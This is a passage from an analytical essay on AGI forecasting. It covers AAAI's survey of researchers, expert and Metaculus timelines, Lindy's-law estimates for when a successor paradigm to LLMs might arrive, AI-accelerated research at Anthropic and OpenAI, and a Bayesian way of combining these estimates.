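Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president, chose 24 experienced researchers to write the report. She also wanted the opinion of "the entire AAAI community", so the society's staff sent out a survey, and 475 people responded. About 67 percent gave academia as their main affiliation and 19 percent gave corporate research. About a fifth were students. Rossi doesn't say in her introduction how many people received the survey, so readers cannot tell what share replied or whether doubters were more likely to reply.

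The report's introduction gives no dates for the survey. The panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) covered the finished report on 7 March, so respondents answered before then, when they could have seen at most the first reasoning models.

The 76 percent may also come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents could skip topics. Slightly over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, 36 percent answered those for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31 percent answered those on robots and other AI with a body. In the chapter on ethics, percentages such as 58.75 and 71.88 match a group of 160 respondents. If the AGI questions drew a share in this range, between about 150 and 260 people answered them. The margin of error would then be only five to seven percentage points. A bigger worry is that people who chose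 to answer questions about AGI may think differently from those who skipped them.

Journalists then changed the question or the answer. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reported that scaling "will not be sufficient", which replaces "unlikely" with a definite no. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* applied the answer to LLMs, although AAAI's phrase covers all current approaches. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reported that AAAI had asked whether neural networks alone would be enough. That is closer to a different question, on which 61.8 percent estimated that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. This estimate is hard to apply to an LLM that writes programs for an interpreter to run, because there is no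 standard way to measure the symbolic share.

### What the 76 percent leaves open

The survey answer supports the claim of a limit but gives little indication of how large a change would overcome it. Respondents might disagree, for example, about whether continual learning is a new approach or a refinement of the current one, as Genewein and colleagues consider it. Many respondents probably had changes within deep learning in mind. When AAAI asked how to make AI more factual, 73 percent rated research on new neural network architectures as important or very important, a higher share than for any of the other five options.

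The answer also has no date attached, so it doesn't show how soon a respondent expects a successor. A researcher who expects one in 2028 and another who expects it in 2080 can both tick "very unlikely". The panel itself was not uniformly pessimistic, and its chapter on AI with a body reports "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to human-level performance.

The answer also does not show that large effects require AGI. In its chapter on ethics and safety, the panel calls for immediate attention to AI-driven cybercrime and autonomous weapons. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), an earlier survey of researchers in natural language processing, found that 23 percent thought AI could plausibly bring revolutionary change but did not think AGI should be an important concern for their field.

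Finally, 76 percent is the share of respondents who think scaling is unlikely to yield AGI, not the probability that it won't. Suppose those respondents put the chance that it will at 10 percent and the rest put it at 60 percent. The average is then 22 percent. If the doubters instead say 40 percent and the others 80 percent, the average is about 50 percent. The survey result would be the same in both cases, because the 76 percent figure doesn't reflect how strongly the doubters doubt. Even if all respondents thought the chance was 30 percent, they could all answer "unlikely", and it would still be a serious mistake to put the chance at zero.

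### Forecasts with dates

Other groups have asked people for dates, and Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare many of these forecasts in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. In early 2026, they still treated a 2023 survey as the latest large survey of experts. The research group AI Impacts had asked nearly 3,000 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives their combined answer as a 25 percent chance by the early 2030s and a 50 percent chance by 2047. In the survey a year earlier, the 50 percent date was 2060.

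AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The 50 percent date was 2116, 69 years after the date for every task. This gap makes little sense, since an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the economic deployment that full automation also requires, but AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Respondents probably pictured different things when they read "occupation" and "task", and few had worked out a date before they saw the question. The answers are therefore better evidence that the mood has changed than of when machines will reach either milestone.

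That change was sudden. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which researchers gave human-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2060. Among those who had answered a similar survey a few years earlier, the date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small to rule out chance. Researchers' estimate was 2060 again in the 2022 survey, and it jumped to 2047 in the survey after the release of ChatGPT.

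The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys a standing panel of experts, along with superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. FRI counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), FRI reports that the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

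With the condition included, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI, as FRI defines it, by 2050 (half of 80 percent), rather than an even chance. But in the same panel's first results, from November 2025, the median expert predicted that by 2040 AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century", as Sarma and colleagues note. On these figures, experts expect very large effects at least ten years before they expect FRI's version of AGI.

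Anyone can make a prediction on the forecasting website Metaculus. According to Sarma and colleagues, the crowd's median date for AGI was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. It had been earlier in March 2025, when Benjamin Todd's review of forecasts gave it as 2031. By 26 July 2026 it was October 2032. To count as AGI, a system has to pass several concrete tests, including assembling a model car and holding a long conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person. Metaculus also has an easier question on "weakly general AI", which doesn't require any robotics, and the date for that was August 2028. Sarma and colleagues think that such checkable targets probably make Metaculus dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

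The AI Futures Project, a small group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and what will follow. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI systems that take over AI research within about two years. In December 2025 the group released a new forecasting model that put full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had, mostly because the group expected AI to speed up research less in the meantime.

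A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A tenfold increase takes 23 months at the older pace and about 14 at the newer one. The faster pace again favours earlier dates, provided that success on longer test tasks carries over to real research.

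Some forecasts can't help settle whether current systems are limited, because they assume an answer. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to match the human brain and when somebody could afford it, arriving at a median date of about 2050. Updates with newer data give dates around 2030. But the method assumes that training with enough computing power produces human-level ability. If today's systems lack something that computing power cannot supply, the date is wrong even if the figures for chips and prices are accurate.

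Sarma and colleagues think the general shift towards earlier dates is more convincing because it appears across independent methods. The methods differ, but the people who use them see the same model releases and read each other's forecasts, so excitement could shift all their forecasts at once, as ChatGPT's release probably did.

### Where forecasters have been wrong

Forecasting panels have often underestimated AI on tests with clear answers. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of several test scores. The forecasters expected the best model to solve about 13 percent of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, by mid-2022. The best model solved 50 percent. In a 2022 tournament run by FRI, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it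 an 8.6 percent chance. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

FRI's 2025 panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it at 81 percent or more, and another quarter at 30 percent or less. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis came about a year later. If the chance were the same every year, 30 percent by 2040 would mean about 2 percent in the first year, and 81 percent would mean about 10 percent, so even the optimists had reason to be surprised. Whether the proof counts depends on how FRI treats Levent Alpöge's part in it, and on whether the Clay Institute's slow procedure matters. In another 2026 report, FRI said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

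Panels have also overestimated progress. Steinhardt's forecasters expected image classifiers to improve faster than they did at resisting pictures altered to fool them. Some bold predictions from companies can soon be checked. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027.

The only AGI forecasts anyone has been able to score are old ones whose dates have passed. Forecasters' mistakes about test scores are only indirect evidence about their AGI forecasts, because models do better on tests than in ordinary work. A forecaster could underestimate every mathematics benchmark and still be right that AI will not replace the 90th-percentile lawyer before 2050. But if a forecaster gave a test result low odds because they thought the systems could not reason, and the systems then achieved it, that is some evidence against the forecaster's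 belief about reasoning.

Long-range dates have another weakness. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that people tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they make the prediction, although they studied only a small collection of predictions. The 2023 survey and the 2026 FRI panel both fit this pattern, with median dates 24 years ahead, but the 2019 survey's date was 41 years ahead. If the pattern holds, a forecast of about 24 years may reflect little more than a belief that AGI will arrive within the forecaster's lifetime, but not soon.

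### RAND's three groups

Sarma and colleagues suggest that decision-makers should look at the reasoning behind the dates instead of averaging them. They sort opinion into three groups:

| Group | What its members expect | Implied dates |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | More computing power, plus AI that helps with research, will be enough | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Paradigm shift advocates | Deep learning is a sound foundation but needs significant new ideas | AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, or in the 2050s and later if the changes have to be radical |
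| Economic skeptics | Society will absorb even very capable AI slowly | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later, with no agreed date for AGI |

The middle group shows why the 76 percent is a weak guide to timing. Its members all doubt that scaling is enough, but their dates differ by decades. LeCun, who belongs to this group, wrote in October 2024 that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", while warning that it could take much longer. A decade from then is 2034, two years after the Metaculus date. His timeline may be closer to those of some believers in scaling than to those of other critics of LLMs who expect AGI after 2050.

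The economic skeptics, among them Narayanan and Kapoor, disagree with the other groups on a separate question, how quickly AI will change work. A person can believe both that scaling will produce AGI by 2030 and that offices will look much the same in 2040. Sarma and colleagues call the groups ideal types and do not say how many people belong to each, so the table does not help decide which group is right.

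Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5) wrote most of the RAND report, and researchers directed, checked and revised the text. They removed references to papers that did not exist, and they saw no sign that the errors were biased in one direction. Some errors remain, such as calling LeCun Meta's chief AI scientist after he had left and giving two different definitions of the machine intelligence that AI Impacts asked about, one much easier to meet than the other. These errors do not undermine the three groups, but they are a good reason to check the report's figures against the original surveys.

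### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

AI companies have an interest in forecasting early dates for transformative AI, because such forecasts help them raise money and recruit staff. Large technology firms are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year in the expectation of transformative AI, and investors may treat this spending as evidence that insiders know something outsiders don't. But Sarma and colleagues point out that the biggest spenders often make the boldest forecasts, so the spending is not independent evidence for those forecasts. A firm may also spend heavily on something it thinks unlikely, because it would be ruined if a rival achieved it first.

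Sceptics have interests too. If scaling is enough, a university group without thousands of chips has little to contribute, and funders may stop paying for other approaches. In *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at universities, argue for continued funding. They present six alternatives to the current paradigm, including neuro-symbolic AI, brain-like hardware and quantum AI, and hope to correct the idea that "AI is done, except for the scaling". They describe these futures as possible rather than likely, so their paper is not a forecast.

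One of the six, multi-agent AI, has already partly arrived without a new architecture. Jensen and colleagues contrast teams of specialised agents with single LLMs, but developers now build such teams out of LLMs. The agents that broke into Hugging Face divided work and passed messages in much the way the paper describes. Someone who counted multi-agent AI as a new paradigm in 2025 could have been right that a new paradigm was needed but still have badly misjudged how long it would take.

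Self-interest can also affect opinions about policy. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 70 percent of respondents to AAAI's survey opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place. The survey cannot show whether they opposed a pause because they think AGI is far away, or think AGI is far away because they don't want their work interrupted.

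Selection may explain more of the disagreement than conscious self-interest does. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to join an AI company or forecast on Metaculus, and people who doubt it are more likely to stay with other research. Members of each group can then sincerely report that most of their colleagues agree with them. Even if everyone answers honestly, a survey of AAAI's community, which is two thirds academic, will tend to find more doubt than a survey at OpenAI would.

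Statements that go against the speaker's own side deserve extra attention. The AI Futures Project became famous for an early forecast, then moved it later. On the other side, Henry Kautz of the University of Virginia chaired the AAAI chapter on factual accuracy, which found the problem "far from solved". Yet he told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimate the best systems, and that perceptions lag the technology by a year or two. If he is right, many of AAAI's respondents were judging models from 2023.

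## If a new paradigm is needed, how long might it take?

Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks that many people who say LLMs cannot become AGI conclude that AGI is too far off to worry about without estimating when something better will arrive. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that they are right about LLMs and tries to estimate how long a new paradigm would take.

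Alexander pictures AI designs as an evolutionary tree. The further back a critic places the last common ancestor of LLMs and AGI, the larger the advance the critic thinks is missing. Alexander expects AGI to be a neural network, because the human brain is one, and probably to use deep learning. LeCun and Marcus mostly think the field went wrong with LLMs, so for them the missing advance is about as large as the transformer, which appeared nine years ago. A harsher critic might think AGI needs an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

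### Lindy's law

Alexander estimates the wait with a rule of thumb, Lindy's law. Under this rule, something that has lasted n years has an even chance of lasting another n years.

The rule follows from one assumption. Let a be the number of years since the last comparable advance and T the number of years until the next, so that the whole gap is a + T years long. If today is equally likely to fall at any point in the gap, the share that has already passed, a/(a + T), is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The wait is longer than t years whenever that share is smaller than a/(a + t), so the chance of a longer wait is

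P(T > t) = a/(a + t)

For the transformer, a is 9. The chance of waiting more than nine years is 9/18, so the median wait is nine years. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, which leaves a 25 percent chance that the advance comes within three years. For deep learning, a is 16, so the median wait is 16 years, with a 25 percent chance that the advance comes within about five. Alexander concludes that even someone who is sure that AGI needs a new paradigm should see a 25 percent chance of getting it within three to five years. That is about as soon as many believers in scaling expect AGI. The formula also gives a 10 percent chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 81 years.

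The transformer's nine years are only weak evidence about when a successor will arrive. If such advances came every six months, another would almost certainly have arrived by now, but nine years without one is little help in judging whether the usual gap is ten years or fifty. A forecaster who assumes that advances arrive at a constant average rate, and who begins by treating every possible rate as equally likely, gets the same formula as Lindy's law. The law is therefore a way to forecast from near-total ignorance, and anyone who knows something specific about AI research should be able to improve on it.

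The rule can be tested on Alexander's own list of landmarks, which has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. A forecaster who applied the rule in 1976 would have put the median date at 1985, but the wait was 34 years. The rule gave a wait that long a 21 percent chance, so this miss doesn't refute it. If the forecaster had repeated the exercise every year, only the "25 percent" forecasts made in the last quarter of the gap would have come true. That holds for a gap of any length, so the rule works well for people who ask at a random moment.

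But people don't ask at random moments. The transformer's recent success has prompted them to ask about its successor. If such questions tend to come early in a gap, the rule makes the wait look shorter than it is. The forecast date also moves later as time passes. In 2026 the median is 2035, but if no successor has appeared by 2030, it will be 2043.

### Which advances count?

A forecaster could instead assume that advances arrive at a known average rate and that the chance of a new one doesn't depend on how long ago the last one was. If advances come every m years on average, the chance of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−t/m). Seven years passed between deep learning and the transformer, and with m = 7 the chance within three years is about 35 percent. That is higher than Alexander's 25 percent, but it is based on only one interval between advances.

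Alexander's list also includes the first neural networks in the 1950s, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and chain of thought in 2024. The answer depends heavily on which of these a forecaster counts:

| Assumption | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindy's law, counting from chain of thought | 60% | 83% | 2 years |
| Lindy's law, counting from the transformer | 25% | 53% | 9 years |
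| Lindy's law, counting from deep learning | 16% | 38% | 16 years |
| Constant rate, one advance every 7 years | 35% | 76% | 5 years |
| Constant rate, two advances since 1967 | 10% | 29% | 20 years |

The last row counts only deep learning and the transformer as large enough, which gives one advance every 29.5 years. None of the rows is obviously wrong. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures of AI ability show strong evidence of an acceleration that the institute attributes to reasoning models. The 2024 advance therefore belongs on the list if judged by its effects, but a critic who demands a new architecture should leave it out, because those models kept the transformer.

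The dates are also uncertain, because people usually recognise a landmark only in hindsight. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer in 2017, presented it mainly as a better way to translate text. Its successor may already exist in an obscure paper, in which case the remaining wait is the time it takes somebody to notice and develop it.

One weakness in Alexander's argument is that the next advance as large as the transformer may not be the one AGI requires. If only half of such advances supply what is missing, the 35 percent chance within three years falls to 19 percent. If AGI instead needs two such advances, the chance falls to 7 percent. It could plausibly need two, since LeCun wants better world models and Sutton wants learning that continues after training.

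Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than Lindy's law implies. Discoveries tend to get harder as a field uses up its easy ideas, but fields also attract more researchers, and he thinks the two effects usually cancel out. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, but most of the new money and people have gone into LLMs. Alexander expects this to continue as long as LLMs keep improving, because leading laboratories won't risk a new paradigm they don't need. If scaling stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories try the proposals they already have, and then for progress to resume where it left off.

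Genewein and colleagues also think that a true paradigm shift will probably come in response to a ceiling. This view weakens the formulas in the table, which treat the wait as independent of how well LLMs are doing. If the serious search begins only when LLMs stall, a forecaster has to predict the stall first. Genewein and colleagues consider paradigm shifts "near impossible" to predict. Researchers can fit a curve to past scaling results and extend it, but they can't do that for an idea nobody has had. A shift could still come soon, and they warn against dismissing the possibility because it is hard to forecast.

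### From invention to effect

A new idea takes time to affect the world after publication. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, so a forecaster who expects the same lag should add five years to every date in the table. For a transformer-sized advance, this moves the 25 percent point from 2029 to 2034.

Alexander thinks the next lag will be much shorter. He argues that most of the five years went into building larger models, and that the computing power for that now exists. If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading lab that believes in it could quickly train a model about the size of a human brain.

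The history only partly supports him. The largest transformer of 2017 had about 213 million weights, and OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion by 2020, so scaling up took roughly three years. Over the next two years, OpenAI learned to train such models on human feedback, which made them much better at following instructions. Alexander lists that training method as a separate landmark. Existing chips could have shortened the scaling but would have done much less to speed up the work on human feedback. With a lag of two years, the 25 percent point is 2031.

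Other lags have been much longer or shorter. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularised backpropagation in 1986, but AlexNet did not win over most of the field until 2012. A new idea can have an effect sooner if it has more in common with existing systems. Chain of thought went from research papers in 2022 to OpenAI's o1 in 2024 because it needed no new kind of model.

#### The hardware lottery

Existing computing power helps only if the new method runs well on existing chips. In a 2020 essay, *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that a research idea often succeeds because it suits the hardware and software of its time, even when it isn't the best idea. Neural networks took decades to succeed partly because ordinary processors were bad at the calculations they need. Graphics chips, designed for video games, turned out to be very good at them. In 2012 researchers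 at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another team did similar work with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

The transformer also had the luck to suit existing hardware, because its parallel processing relies on large matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do extremely fast. A method that has to learn from one experience before it moves on to the next would leave most of the chip idle. Suppose a transformer uses 40 percent of a chip's capacity and the new method uses only 2 percent. A data centre with 100,000 chips would then give the new method only as much computation as a transformer gets from 5,000. The laboratory could design better chips, but Hooker estimated that developing a new chip takes two to three years, and few companies will pay for one before the method has been shown to work.

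How long a new paradigm might take depends partly on whether it needs new hardware. LeCun's JEPA models are transformers and run on today's chips. Some of the shifts Genewein and colleagues imagine, such as spiking neurons or analog computing, would probably need new hardware.

A new paradigm might also start without many of the algorithmic improvements made to the old one. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. Cheaper hardware contributes a factor of 1.5, larger investments 2.5, and better algorithms 3. A successor invented in 2030 could use all the new chips, but many of the better algorithms are improvements to transformers. If none carried over, the successor would miss four years of threefold gains and start a factor of 81 behind in effective compute. Some would carry over, and a very good idea could make up the difference. But such a handicap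 might lead a laboratory to reject a promising method after a small test.

Collecting data can also cause delay. The transformer's designers could use text already on the internet, but a system that learns by acting in the physical world needs experience that somebody has to collect. More chips can speed up a simulation, but a year of real experience on a single robot arm still takes a year to collect.

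### Can present systems help find their successor?

All of these estimates assume that people do the research. If LLMs can do much of it, past gaps may be a poor guide to the next one.

The companies report rapid growth in AI-led research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude worked under human supervision. The figure is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading.

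The same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By October the typical OpenAI researcher was using about $2,400 worth of agents a day at the company's list prices, and the agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day. These figures measure how much OpenAI uses its agents, not how much the agents contribute.

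#### How much faster is progress?

METR, an outside group, tried to measure AI's contribution by spending eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the speedup on that index as 1.9-fold, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of it.

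There are several reasons for caution. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* notes that the index may exaggerate the gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the increase falls to 1.4-fold when METR includes other developers' models.

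OpenAI's measurements suggest a smaller change. Its models have gained 16.4 points a year on a similar index since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is 17 percent faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for the field since late 2024. By contrast, Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. But developers in METR's 2025 trial felt faster with AI when they were actually slower, so the index is the better guide.

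If new paradigms normally arrive every seven years and AI doubles the speed of the search, the chance of one arriving within three years rises from 35 to 58 percent. With OpenAI's figure of a 17 percent speedup, it rises only to 39 percent. But both companies measured how quickly existing kinds of model improve, and the search for a new kind may not speed up by the same factor.

#### Who has the ideas?

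OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited people with every main idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said some ideas came from conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea himself but got it to work well only after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The researchers who work on later training and on safety credited people with all the main ideas for both models.

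These recollections are few, and the ideas in them improved a current kind of model rather than replacing it. But they suggest that agents now do more in AI research than carry out instructions. The same researchers complained that agents lack "research taste", the sense of which questions are worth pursuing, though one had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

The agents are also uneven at research, which OpenAI calls a "jagged frontier". They succeeded at 72 percent of technical questions but at only 29 percent of tasks in building environments for training and testing models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and according to Infobae, the company warned that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers give the agents.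 A new paradigm would probably need new training environments and software, so agents may be least reliable at some of the work it requires.

Sarma and colleagues describe a view on which the agents' weakness in ideas is fundamental, and current architectures may be unable to reach AGI or to invent the architecture that would. If new paradigms require creative leaps that LLMs can't make, people have to make them first. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis counts somewhat against this view, since Claude seems to have found much of the route to it. But that problem was precisely stated and a computer could check every step of the proof, whereas nobody can state precisely what the next paradigm has to do.

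Even if the view is right, LLMs could still shorten the wait by testing people's ideas. Suppose half the time needed to find a new paradigm goes into conceptual work that AI cannot help with, and AI doubles the speed of the rest. The search then takes three quarters as long, and the chance of success within three years rises from 35 to 44 percent.

#### Feedback loops

The economists Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill have examined whether the feedback behind an intelligence explosion could become strong enough to sustain itself. A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose each improvement makes possible a further improvement k times as large. The total is

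1 + k + k² + k³ + …

which adds up to 1/(1 − k) if k is less than 1. With k at 0.5, feedback doubles the original gain and then fades away. With k at 0.9, it multiplies the gain by ten. If k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and progress continues until something outside the loop, such as the supply of chips, stops it.

Nobody has measured k. It rises as AI takes over more of the research and falls as good ideas become harder to find. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic, but one year of measured acceleration is not enough to tell whether k is above or below 1. In a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR thinks AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

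If LLMs are a dead end, as some think, a strong loop might only help researchers reach the limits of LLMs sooner. That would still affect when a successor arrives, because both Alexander and Genewein et al. expect the serious search for one to begin when those limits are reached.

### How much warning would there be?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, agrees with the sceptics that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in essentially every field. But he expects another paradigm to get there, "probably" in 5 to 25 years. He thinks it could go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most, and perhaps within a single training run. Forecasters often assume instead that a new paradigm would be visible for years before it became important, as the transformer was.

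His main evidence is the human brain. The instructions for building it fit into a fairly small genome, and people invented farming, computers and rockets with the same basic brain design. He infers that human intelligence relies on a fairly simple learning method that nobody has yet discovered.

Byrnes expects the last stage to be fast because such a system would learn differently from an LLM. An LLM gets useful abilities early by imitating what people have written, but he thinks imitation becomes much less helpful once a model has caught up with human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to work out nearly everything for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess by playing against itself. It would look unimpressive next to LLMs for a long time, but a method that could reach human level unaided could probably keep improving with little extra work. Byrnes guesses that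 the last stage would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and that a single gaming graphics chip might be enough to train a system of human ability. If so, the hardware lottery would hardly matter, and tens of thousands of groups could build one.

Byrnes admits that these numbers are guesses. He also concedes that very profitable technologies rarely come from a sudden breakthrough that somebody could have made years earlier. One of his replies is that simple solutions to hard problems can take a long time to find, and his example was the Riemann Hypothesis, which was still open at the time. The proof that arrived in November 2026 was not simple. Even the shortest version ran to about 76,000 lines of code. A shorter proof may exist, but so far his example fits a long accumulation of work better than a single missing insight. An LLM did much of that work, whereas Byrnes expects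 LLMs to remain ordinary research aids, like search engines.

The opposing view, which Sarma and colleagues trace to Christiano, is that AI will speed up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically. People would use each improvement and see its effects before the next one arrived. Byrnes replies that something would have to hold a new system back at the stage where it is impressive but not yet superhuman, and he cannot see what that would be. One possible answer is that learning methods usually work badly before they work well. The first brain-like systems might need years of adjustment, during which their progress would be visible.

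If Christiano is right, the current lack of a convincing rival to LLMs is decent evidence that no successor will have large effects within the next few years, but if Byrnes is right, the world would look the same now whether the successor was two or twenty years away.

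## How confident should a forecast be that today's systems will stay limited?

Suppose somebody is 95 percent sure that today's systems could never become AGI. It may seem to follow that the chance of AGI within ten years is at most 5 percent. But that leaves out the chance that a successor arrives in time, so the forecast needs two terms:

P(AGI by T) = p·S(T) + (1 − p)·N(T)

Here p is the chance that the current paradigm suffices for AGI. S(T) is the chance that it produces AGI by year T if it does suffice, and N(T) is the chance that a successor paradigm produces AGI by year T if it doesn't.

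### A ten-year forecast

These inputs are illustrative. Setting S to 0.7 leaves a 30 percent chance that money, chips, laws or technical difficulty delay AGI beyond ten years even though the paradigm suffices. For N, applying Lindy's law from the transformer onward gives an 8/17 chance of an equally large advance within eight years, which leaves two of the ten years to turn the invention into a working system. If only half of such advances supply what is missing, N is half of 8/17, or 0.235.

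A convenient first value for p is 0.24. A reader would get it by treating the 76 percent in AAAI's survey as the probability of a limit, which it is not. The forecast is then

0.24 × 0.7 + 0.76 × 0.235 ≈ 0.35

A much firmer sceptic, with p at 0.05, gets

0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.235 ≈ 0.26

Raising the confidence in a limit from 76 to 95 percent therefore lowers the forecast by only nine points. Rearranging the formula as N + p(S − N) shows why. Someone certain of the limit would still forecast N, and with these inputs every ten points of extra confidence lower the forecast by less than five points.

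Different views about successors change the result much more. Every row below keeps S at 0.7 and allows two years for development. The two slower rows assume one large advance every 29.5 years.

| What AGI needs if the current paradigm is not enough | N | Forecast if p = 0.5 | If p = 0.24 | If p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two more advances, at the slow rate | 3% | 37% | 19% | 6% |
| One more, at the slow rate, and half of them suffice | 12% | 41% | 26% | 15% |
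| One more, by Lindy's law, and half of them suffice | 23.5% | 47% | 35% | 26% |
| One more, by Lindy's law, and any will do | 47% | 59% | 53% | 48% |

For the firm sceptic in the last column, nearly the whole forecast depends on N. To get the total down to 5 percent, the sceptic would need an N below 1.6 percent. Arguments about what LLMs cannot do don't justify an N that low unless they also show that the missing piece is very hard to find.

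If LLMs fail because intelligence is much more complicated than researchers thought, that is a reason to lower both p and N. But if they fail because of one identifiable omission, such as the lack of lasting learning, N should be higher because researchers know where to look.

The formula also requires a fixed boundary between "current" and "successor". A forecaster might first count continual learning as a refinement of the current paradigm and later call it a new paradigm. This change lowers p, but N must rise enough to keep the total the same, because only the label has changed.

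The sum covers only AGI. Large cyberattacks, for example, may not need it, so a forecast of AI's dangers has to add them separately.

### What a passed barrier should change

If a sceptic says that present systems will never do some particular thing and a system then does it, the sceptic should become less confident that such systems will stay limited. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the probability of the event if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the event if it is false.

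Suppose a forecaster starts with an 80 percent chance of a limit, or odds of 4 to 1, and gives systems a 0.3 chance of passing a barrier if there is a limit and a 0.8 chance if there is none. If systems pass it, the odds are multiplied by 0.3/0.8 and fall to 1.5 to 1, or 60 percent. If they pass a second barrier with the same chances, the odds fall to 0.5625 to 1, or 36 percent. With S and N as before, the ten-year forecast rises from 33 percent to 42 percent after the first barrier and 53 percent after the second.

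If the systems had not passed the first barrier by the agreed date, the forecaster should have raised their confidence that today's systems will stay limited from 80 percent to 93 percent. Someone who updates only on successes will end up believing in scaling whatever happens.

The second update is valid only if the second test provides new evidence. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format as ARC-AGI-1, so a system that has passed one has a good chance of passing the other for the same reason. Suppose that, after the first pass, a second pass was 90 percent likely if there is a limit and 95 percent likely if there isn't. The second pass then lowers the probability of a limit only from 60 to 59 percent.

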